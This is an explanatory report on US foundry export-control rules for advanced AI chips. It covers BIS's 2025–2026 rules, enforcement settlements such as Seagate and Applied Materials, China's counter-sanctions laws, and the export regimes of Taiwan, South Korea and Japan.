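The rule still relies partly on trust. The foundry accepts an approved designer's performance figures without measuring them, and it may depend on company records to establish that an authorised designer has no Chinese parent. The main change is that BIS now decides which designers' statements a foundry can rely on, whereas previously each foundry judged its own customers.

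### Did the rule still apply after May 2025?

Treating a chip as controlled matters only if a controlled chip needs a licence for its destination. The foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had created days earlier in the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not make clear what would happen to the foundry rule.

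Shipments to China were not much affected, because older controls still required a licence to send controlled chips there. The doubt was about designers in other countries. If a little-known company in Malaysia ordered a 600 mm² die, the foundry would still have to presume that the die was controlled, but it could argue that no enforceable rule required a licence to send it to Malaysia. A front company for Huawei could have used that gap.

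Some press reports went further and wrongly treated the foundry rule itself as abandoned. *美共和党要员促政府堵漏洞 防先进晶片流向受制裁中企*, a version of a Reuters story in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the rule before it took effect. Tom's Hardware named it as the rule that the administration had said it wouldn't enforce. But companies had to comply with the rule from 31 January 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would hardly have extended a deadline in April 2026 for a rule it had abandoned. The extension doesn't settle whether the worldwide licence requirement still applied, however.

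At a congressional hearing in July 2026, Representative Young Kim asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether foundries needed approval to make AI chips for an unapproved designer from a country that wasn't restricted. According to *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*, from Taiwan's UDN, Kessler replied that supplying front companies for restricted countries' firms was certainly a violation, and that the rules were clear and had no loophole. His reply didn't address Kim's question, because a foundry that knows it is dealing with a front company already has to refuse, whereas the presumption is meant to catch front companies that the foundry hasn't recognised.

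Representative John Moolenaar raised the problem again in a letter to Kessler dated 6 August, which the House Select Committee on China (2026) published. He wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, and that many in the industry seemed to think the licence requirement still applied. He warned that others might decide the requirement no longer applied, or use the ambiguity as a defence in a future case.

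Moolenaar proposed that BIS either issue guidance confirming the requirement or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and add a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging firms to § 744.23 of the EAR. In the letter, he also asked for a briefing by 31 August that would cover whether BIS had found any chips diverted because a foundry ignored the rule. Kessler is not known to have replied publicly, but the rule BIS issued in November closely resembles the second proposal.

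### What changed on 19 November 2026?

The new rule removed most of the doubt by adding a licence requirement that doesn't depend on the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review, § 744.23 now requires a licence to ship an advanced logic chip specified under 3A090.a to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Neither the unknown company in Malaysia nor a customer it names in Germany can therefore receive the 600 mm² die without a licence.

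BIS also closed both transistor-count routes to designers located in a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries that it added to its licence requirements on the same day. The routes are also closed to designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in any of these countries, so a foundry has to check both the designer's location and its parent's headquarters.

| Route | Evidence | For designers in the restricted countries since November 2026 |
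|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | Designer's TPP and performance density | Open, but Chinese companies can't gain approval |
| Authorised designer | The same, with quarterly reports by the foundry | Open only to those that meet the headquarters and ownership conditions |
| Foundry packages the chip | Transistor count | Closed |
| Approved firm packages the chip | Transistor count | Closed |

The Shanghai company's small camera chip is now treated the same way as the large one. The foundry can show that the small chip has only 22.5 billion transistors, but that no longer overcomes the presumption, and the company can't become approved or authorised. On this reading, a Chinese designer's phone or car processor needs a licence if a foundry outside China makes it at 16/14 nanometres or below. This restriction is much broader than one would expect from the 3A090 thresholds. The Bureau of Industry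 and Security says it wants "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced production lines elsewhere, and a licence requirement provides that oversight.

Designers in friendly countries can also have difficulties. Holland & Knight point out that a company with its headquarters outside Taiwan and groups A:1 and A:5 can't be authorised, and name Israel as the most notable example. Unless BIS has already approved an Israeli start-up, its foundry needs a licence to ship the start-up's new data-centre accelerator, even to Israel. The start-up may apply for approval, since only companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or a D:5 country are excluded, but applying doesn't give it the 180 days of authorised status that a German or Korean applicant would get.

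An Israeli company with a small chip is better placed, though this is less certain. BIS describes the change as covering designers in places that face a licence requirement for advanced AI chips, and it has previously exempted partner countries in group D:4, including Israel, from such requirements. If it has done the same here, the company can still use the transistor count. But National Law Review mentions no exception for Israel when describing the closed routes, so the foundry should check the text of the new note to 3A090.a before relying on the count.

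The position is clear for Singapore, which is one of the five named countries and is outside A:1 and A:5. A Singaporean designer must get BIS's approval even for an ordinary phone chip; otherwise its foundry must get a licence. The location test may also apply to a US company's design subsidiary in Singapore. In 2025 the industry asked whether the parent's approval protects such a subsidiary.

BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so some of these conditions may still change.

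### Cost, prototypes and lost customers

When it issued the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 375 more licence applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other submissions, which would take companies 385 hours in total:

385 × 60 ÷ 1,704 ≈ 13.6 minutes each

Some of these may be short notices, but 14 minutes is very little time to investigate a designer's owners, managers and bank payments. The cost is still small compared with the price of designing an advanced chip. Delay is probably the greater burden, especially for a start-up waiting for BIS's approval.

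US chip companies argued that the rule caught too many harmless chips. In its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (March 2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It also asked for an exemption for shared prototype wafers, on which several customers each get a few hundred dies, and suggested a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer. The prototype exemption seems reasonable, because even 600 powerful dies would be a tiny fraction of the more than two million that reportedly reached Huawei. A general exemption for small dies would be riskier, because a customer could put several into one package. The association offered to exclude dies with HBM or fast links to other dies from that exemption.

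The association also had two technical complaints. A foundry that relies on an approved packaging firm needs the firm's attestation before it can send the wafers. The package doesn't exist at that point, so in practice the firm can only attest to the planned design. BIS could deal with this by asking for confirmation after packaging. The association also wanted BIS to exclude dummy transistors from the count. These do no computing but keep the surface of the wafer even during manufacture. BIS tells companies to count "both active and passive" transistors, which may include dummy transistors.

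### Can a customer split or disguise a design?

Counting all the dies in a package prevents the most obvious workaround, which is to split a design across several smaller dies. Two of the 250 mm² dies from the Shanghai example would have 45 billion transistors between them, so a package containing both would fail. A customer could still have each die packaged separately and connect the chips on a circuit board, but data moves more slowly between packages than within one, so the system would be worse at training large AI models.

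A more serious weakness is that a chip can pass the transistor test and still be a controlled chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,824. A die with 22.5 billion transistors that used them equally well would reach:

22.5 ÷ 80 × 15,824 ≈ 4,450

That is below 4,800, but over an area of 250 mm² it gives a performance density of 17.8, three times the 5.92 threshold in 3A090.a. Even at half the H100's efficiency, the density would be 8.9 and the TPP would be well over the required 1,600, so the chip would still be controlled if it were for data centres.

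BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That looks too confident for a die that contains little except arithmetic circuits. The attestation removes only the presumption, so a foundry that knew the true TPP would still have to treat the chip as controlled. But a customer that lied about its TPP might have evaded the control. The November rule closed this gap for designers in the restricted countries. The gap apparently remains open for a front company in Japan or Germany with no visible Chinese parent, although the new licence requirement would apply if the foundry discovered the chip's real performance.

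A front company could also try to become authorised, which requires the foundry to examine its ownership. The vetting form includes a question about whether its managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on US screening lists. This would help expose a careless front company, but would be less effective against one with newly hired managers and a nominee owner. After the end of 2026, every designer seeking authorisation has to apply to BIS, which can draw on intelligence that a foundry doesn't have.

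### Would Chinese foundries get the business instead?

The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that US controls have led many customers to choose suppliers outside the United States. It also warned that if BIS didn't treat US packaging firms' foreign subsidiaries as approved, the subsidiaries would lose work to foreign competitors without any benefit to national security. BIS can address this concern by approving the subsidiaries, since their parent companies are already responsible for them.

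The November rule creates a harder problem with Chinese designers. A company that can no longer get its camera chip from Taiwan may take the order to SMIC, which would gain revenue and manufacturing experience. But SMIC has a limited number of advanced production lines, and Huawei wants them for its Ascend AI processors, so in the short term making camera chips would leave less capacity for AI chips. Over several years the extra revenue could pay for more lines, which would support the critics' argument. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured how many orders have moved.

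BIS could have written a narrower rule that kept the transistor-count route for Chinese designers but lowered the limit to, say, 10 billion. That would have let foreign foundries keep making many small chips for them while excluding the 22.5-billion-transistor die above. But BIS would have had to rely on what the foundry knew about what happened after packaging, which it evidently no longer wanted to do for these customers.

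### Has the rule stopped a transfer?

No foundry is publicly known to have used the rule to identify and refuse an order that was really for Huawei or another prohibited customer. TSMC reportedly stopped working with both Sophgo and PowerAIR before companies had to comply with the rule. Its reported hold on some shipments for checking in November 2026 shows that the rule affected its behaviour, but not that it found any diversion.

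Moolenaar's letter says that foundries have followed the rule, but it doesn't explain how the committee knows. The statement is also better evidence that foundries complied than that the rule works. BIS could count how many designers failed the vetting from the foundries' quarterly reports, but it hasn't published the number. Front companies that read the rule and decide not to place an order leave no record.

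Patel and colleagues, however, claim without documentation that Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make a 5-nanometre CPU. The presumption would cover that chip, so if TSMC shipped it after January 2025, either somebody overcame the presumption with an attestation or TSMC failed to apply it.

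## What does a foreign supplier risk from Washington, Beijing and its own government?

A foundry that accepts design files that left China without a licence risks a US fine. In the worst case, it could lose access to the US machines and software it needs to make chips. No company is publicly known to have paid a US penalty for receiving such files. Refusing them could break Chinese law, which forbids companies to help enforce some foreign restrictions on Chinese firms. The foundry's own government may also have export rules, as Taiwan does for shipments to Huawei and SMIC.

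### Fines, prison and the loss of US tools

According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount normally rises with inflation every year, but the White House budget office kept the 2025 amounts for 2026 because a government shutdown left it without price data for October 2025 (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) confirms that the freeze covers export control penalties.

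Once a transaction is worth more than $187,237, its value determines the maximum penalty, rather than the fixed amount. A designer doesn't sell its layout to the foundry, so the handover may have no price. If BIS penalised a foundry only for receiving and storing a file, the limit might be $374,474 for each violation. If the foundry had also shipped $50 million worth of chips without a required licence, the limit for those shipments would be $100 million. BIS therefore has a good reason to build its case around the chips, even when the violations began with the file.

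Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, but under the U.S. Code they apply only to people who act wilfully.

For a foundry, a denial order would probably be worse than any fine. It bars a company from taking part in transactions subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from supplying it with items subject to those rules. The standard wording also forbids others to install, maintain or repair controlled US equipment the company already owns. An advanced production line needs constant servicing and spare parts, many of them from US firms, so it could not run normally for long under such an order.

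BIS can also issue temporary denial orders, as it did against Quicksilver, and renew them for up to a year at a time if it sees a pattern of violations. After certain criminal convictions, the Commerce Department can deny export privileges for up to ten years and revoke existing licences.

US officials need less proof to put a company on the Entity List than to fine it. They need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has been involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A company can therefore be listed without having broken any rule. The threat of listing is more credible against a small packaging firm than against TSMC, because listing TSMC would also hurt Nvidia and Apple, which depend on it.

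US officials want larger fines. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that the current maximums were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", and pointed out that the law on military exports allows up to $1.2 million per violation (The Hans India, *US vows tougher export control enforcement*). A bill in Congress would raise the limit to that amount or four times the value of the transaction (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). Legislation to raise the fines was still pending when the think tank CSIS published *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

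Actual penalties have risen sharply. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) cites Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who told Congress that penalties grew from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. By July 2026, he said, administrative penalties for the year were already double the previous year's. A few large settlements account for much of this, so an ordinary supplier can't judge from the totals how likely it is to face a case.

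### Seagate, Exyte and Applied Materials

Three settlements help to show how far BIS will go when goods or companies are outside the United States:

| | Seagate | Exyte | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | US company and its Singapore affiliate | German company, for the conduct of its Shanghai affiliate | US company and its South Korean subsidiary |
| Goods | 7.4 million hard drives | 884 flowmeters and other factory parts | Parts of 56 chipmaking machines |
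| Customer | Huawei | SMIC Beijing | SMIC and its subsidiaries |
| Value | $1.1 billion | $2.85 million | $126.25 million |
| Penalty | $300 million | $1.5 million | $252.5 million |
| Share of twice the value | 14% | 26% | 100% |

Seagate made its hard drives outside the United States, but the Huawei product rule, which took effect in August 2020, brought them under US law because of the equipment in the plants that made them. Seagate's two competitors then stopped selling to Huawei and said so publicly. Seagate kept selling for another 13 months, became Huawei's only source of hard drives and extended it more than $1 billion in credit (BIS, 2023).

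Seagate admitted the conduct and accepted a suspended five-year denial order. The settlement shows that BIS will impose a very large penalty under a foreign direct product rule. A BIS official advised companies that deal with customers covered by these rules to evaluate their "entire manufacturing process" for US technology. A foundry already knows that its lines contain US machines, so it would find it hard to claim ignorance.

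The Exyte case is more relevant to small suppliers. Exyte designs and builds factories, and its Shanghai affiliate was helping to build a chip plant for SMIC Beijing, which was on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the affiliate arranged for suppliers in China to deliver flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar parts to the site. All the parts were EAR99 items and moved only within China.

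BIS charged the German company Exyte with "causing" 13 violations, although distributors, not Exyte's affiliate, made the transfers. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026) describes the distributors as unaffiliated with Exyte. The affiliate knew who the customer was but did not realise that a sale within China could need a US licence. Exyte investigated and reported the matter itself, which probably helped to keep the penalty well below the $5.7 million maximum.

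Sending a drawing could lead to the same result. If a packaging firm's Shanghai office tells a local board maker to send a customer's drawing to a listed company, and the drawing is subject to the EAR, the office may have caused a violation even if it never sent the file itself.

Applied Materials tried to serve SMIC through South Korea. It had been making ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, in Gloucester, Massachusetts. In September 2020 BIS told the company that it needed a licence to supply SMIC. The next day a manager told staff, "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea".

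BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes the new process. After SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the equipment and shipped it to South Korea with nearly all the parts needed to finish it, including the foreign ones. The Korean subsidiary and a contractor then did further assembly and testing, and the subsidiary sent the equipment to China. Some modules were only stored in South Korea.

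The company's trade staff believed that this work "substantially transformed" the equipment into a Korean product, and they counted labour hours to support that conclusion. But substantial transformation is a customs-law test that is not in the EAR, and BIS decided that the equipment had remained American. The de minimis rule did not apply either, because it covers only foreign-made items and the Korean work had not created one.

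BIS limited its reasoning to cases where production begins in the United States and little or nothing comes from elsewhere. It didn't say how much foreign content would have changed the answer. The order concerns hardware, but a design company could make the same mistake. If engineers in California design most of an accelerator and send the layout to colleagues in Seoul for finishing touches and checks, it may still count as US-origin.

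The penalty was exactly twice the value of the goods:

2 × $126,250,150 = $252,500,300

BIS (2026) called the Applied Materials penalty the second-highest in its history. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the violations to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations, and the order uses the same word, yet the company still paid the maximum. That is an uncomfortable precedent for a foundry that relies on its own reading of an ambiguous rule, although General Prohibition 10 at least requires knowledge, unlike the charges against Applied Materials.

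These cases have limits as precedents. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether US law could apply to the conduct. In its settlement, Exyte agreed that BIS had jurisdiction and waived judicial review. Seagate and Applied Materials are also run from California, where the US government can easily collect a fine. An independent foundry in Asia might resist for longer, although it would still need US tools.

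### Has BIS penalised anyone for receiving Chinese design files?

Recent enforcement cases mostly concern goods going into China. Kharon (2026) found that almost all the cases from the first months of 2026 involved shipments to SMIC. One concerned a small Californian company that sold brushes used in chipmaking. BIS also reached a $36 million settlement with the German group Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software that went to a listed company.

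Criminal cases over AI hardware concern finished products too. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (November 2026) reports 17 defendants in six investigations of alleged chip smuggling under the current administration.

The closest precedent is the case against Cadence, which admitted breaching General Prohibition 10 when it transferred circuit designs to Phytium, but that case involved US technology going to a Chinese customer. The investigation of TSMC's work for Sophgo could lead to the first penalty involving design files from China, though BIS could charge TSMC only with shipping the dies.

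The lack of a case doesn't mean BIS has decided to ignore such transfers. The licence requirement for files leaving China dates only from October 2022, and cases can take years. BIS settled with Seagate about a year and a half after the last shipment, with Applied Materials after three and a half years and with Exyte after almost four. Under the usual five-year limit, BIS could still act on the first transfers until October 2027.

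BIS would also find it harder to prove a case about receiving files than one about shipping controlled chips without a licence, because it would have to show what software the designer had used and what the foundry knew.

### Beijing's warning and the laws behind it

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the US guidance on Ascend chips on 21 May 2025, eight days after BIS issued it. Wang (2025), in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, quotes a spokesperson's warning that anyone "implementing or assisting in the enforcement" of the restrictions could be breaking Chinese law. The ministry named the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025), gives Beijing broad discretion to penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions against China.

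China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations and individuals to carry out or help with foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. China had issued detailed rules for applying it two months before the warning. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains that the authorities can summon a company for an interview and order it to change its conduct. A Chinese company that suffers harm can sue to stop the conduct and claim compensation.

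The ministry was responding to guidance about chips and did not mention foundries that turn away design files, but the law's wording is broad enough to cover them. Whether a layout needs a US licence depends partly on where its designer is headquartered, and Chinese officials could easily call that discriminatory.

In April 2026 China issued Decree 834, which protects industrial supply chains, and Decree 835, which counters what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds that the two regulations mostly organise and strengthen tools China had developed since 2020. Decree 835 provides for a "Malicious Entity List", prohibition orders and claims for damages, according to CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026). China Daily reports that Chinese authorities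 will support citizens and organisations that sue.

China began to use these powers within weeks. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes two orders from May:

- On 2 May the Commerce Ministry forbade people and companies in China to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries. This was its first order under blocking rules that had existed since January 2021.
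- On 15 May the Justice Ministry used Decree 835 against a European Union subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. It forbade anyone to help carry out the EU's measures.

CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026) reports that a second announcement about EU subsidy investigations followed on 19 August. None of the three concerned US chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls when BIS issued its May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Liu, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026). Such criticism has no legal effect on a foundry.

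In October 2025 China put TechInsights, the firm that found the TSMC dies in Huawei's processors, on its Unreliable Entity List. A listing can bar a foreign company from trade and investment in China. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) accused TechInsights and other firms of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, hostile statements and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which firm had done what, so the Huawei teardowns are a likely but unproven reason for the listing.

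### A foundry with a Chinese plant refuses an order

Suppose a South Korean company has a foundry near Seoul and a packaging plant in Suzhou. A Shanghai designer wants it to make an AI accelerator far above the US thresholds, but has no BIS licence to send the layout abroad. The head office in Seoul declines the order.

China's 2021 blocking rules apply to the Suzhou plant because they cover the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. However, their ban applies only when there is a prohibition order against a particular foreign measure. The refusal doesn't breach the refinery order, which has nothing to do with chips. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is a greater concern because its ban doesn't depend on a prohibition order.

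It helps that the parent company in Seoul made the decision and its Suzhou subsidiary took no part. But the designer could still sue the parent in a Chinese court and, if it won, would probably try to collect from the parent's assets in China. A Taiwanese foundry would also face uncertainty about whether Beijing, which regards Taiwan as part of China, would accept that it is foreign.

Decree 834 creates a separate risk. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) explains that foreign companies can be investigated if they disrupt supplies to Chinese companies or cause substantial harm by applying discriminatory measures. Consequences include trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions. Declining a new customer seems less likely to count as disruption than stopping production for an existing one, so the foundry has a practical reason, beyond those under US law, to ask about the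 licence before it signs a contract.

BIS expects a foundry to find out who owns its customer, what the chip can do and who will use it, but asking such questions can cause trouble in China. China objected to the breadth of the EU's demands for information about Nuctech, and Debevoise advises companies to avoid overly broad requests to business partners and to keep raw data in China where possible. A lawyer interviewed by Kharon expects some Chinese companies to keep answering such questions to please their Western suppliers, but thinks answers will become harder to get.

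The foundry can reduce the conflict by asking only for what it needs. A copy of the licence, the names of the ultimate parent and the intended customer, and a few performance figures are easier to justify than several years of internal records. The foundry should also word any refusal carefully, because a letter that gives US law as the only reason would be useful evidence for the designer in a Chinese court. If the foundry also has no spare capacity, it can truthfully say so, but if it invents an excuse, its emails could show the court that the excuse was false.

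The position would be much worse if China issued a prohibition order against the US chip rules. Debevoise says that a local subsidiary must obey such an order even if it conflicts with its parent's global policy. If the accelerator's dies then reached Suzhou through another foundry, the plant could not use the lack of a US licence as a reason to refuse to package them. But if it packaged them, BIS could bring a case against the group, and BIS doesn't accept compliance with Chinese law as a defence. The plant could ask China's Commerce Ministry for an exemption, though it might not get one in time.

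Such an order could also hurt the Shanghai designer. Applying to BIS for a licence is a way of complying with the US rules, so the order could forbid the one step that would let a foreign foundry accept the design. China therefore has a reason not to issue one while its designers still want foreign production lines. It has also used its powers sparingly so far, and it could lose supplies and investment if it punished a foreign chipmaker.

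A leading-edge foundry risks more from Washington than from Beijing, because it cannot replace US machines and software, while Chinese designers cannot easily replace the foundry. The balance may be different for a packaging firm that earns most of its money in China and uses older equipment, some of which it could buy outside the United States.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

A supplier's home government can punish it more directly than Washington or Beijing can, but home-country laws mainly control what leaves the country. They don't generally require a foundry to check whether a foreign customer had a US licence to send its design.

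In June 2025 Taiwan's International Trade Administration added 601 organisations from several countries, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list of restricted customers. Taiwanese companies now need a Taiwanese permit to export strategic high-tech goods, software or technology to either company, even if they have a BIS licence. The listing closes a gap between Taiwanese and US law, but it would not have stopped Sophgo's order unless TSMC had recognised that the dies were for Huawei.

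Taiwan's penalties have been modest. Under the Foreign Trade Act as it stood in 2025, unlicensed exports to restricted areas could bring up to five years in prison, but China counted as a restricted area only for certain goods, chiefly chipmaking equipment. For most other unlicensed exports, a company faced a fine of up to NT$3 million (roughly $100,000, less than the price of one server with eight leading AI chips) and a possible suspension of its right to trade.

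In autumn 2026 Taiwan's government planned to make unlawful exports of AI chips a crime. This would matter most to server smugglers, for whom a fine of that size is a business expense. It could also affect a foundry that knowingly shipped accelerators to a front company. It would have less effect on the transfer of design files, because a Taiwanese foundry that receives a layout from Shanghai is importing data, not exporting a chip.

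Under Taiwan's National Security Act, someone who unlawfully passes trade secrets in a "national core key technology" to China can face five to twelve years in prison. These technologies include chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below. The law protects the foundry's own process secrets, so it is relevant when a foundry's employee or supplier leaks them, whatever the status of the customer's design.

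South Korea has a similar law for its "national core technologies", which include some of the methods Samsung and SK Hynix use to design and make memory chips. Before exporting such technology, the owner must get government approval if public money helped develop it, and must otherwise notify the government. Leaking it abroad carries at least three years in prison, and in July 2025 the maximum fine rose from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won. A Korean memory maker that sends detailed design data to a Chinese customer may therefore need to notify the Korean government or get its approval, as well as meet US export rules.

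Japan requires a licence to send specified technology abroad and, in some cases, to share it with a foreigner inside Japan. The European Union has a blocking law of its own, but it covers US measures on Cuba and Iran, so a European packaging firm can't cite it as a reason to ignore the US chip rules.

Home governments also affect how well Washington can investigate. BIS has no police powers in Singapore, so its agents worked with Singaporean law enforcement officials when they investigated Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting AI chips. In June 2025 they inspected the premises together, and the BIS agents interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation. If a foreign foundry were suspected of working from unlicensed Chinese files, US agents would need similar help to see its records on site, or would have to rely on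 what the foundry chose to hand over.
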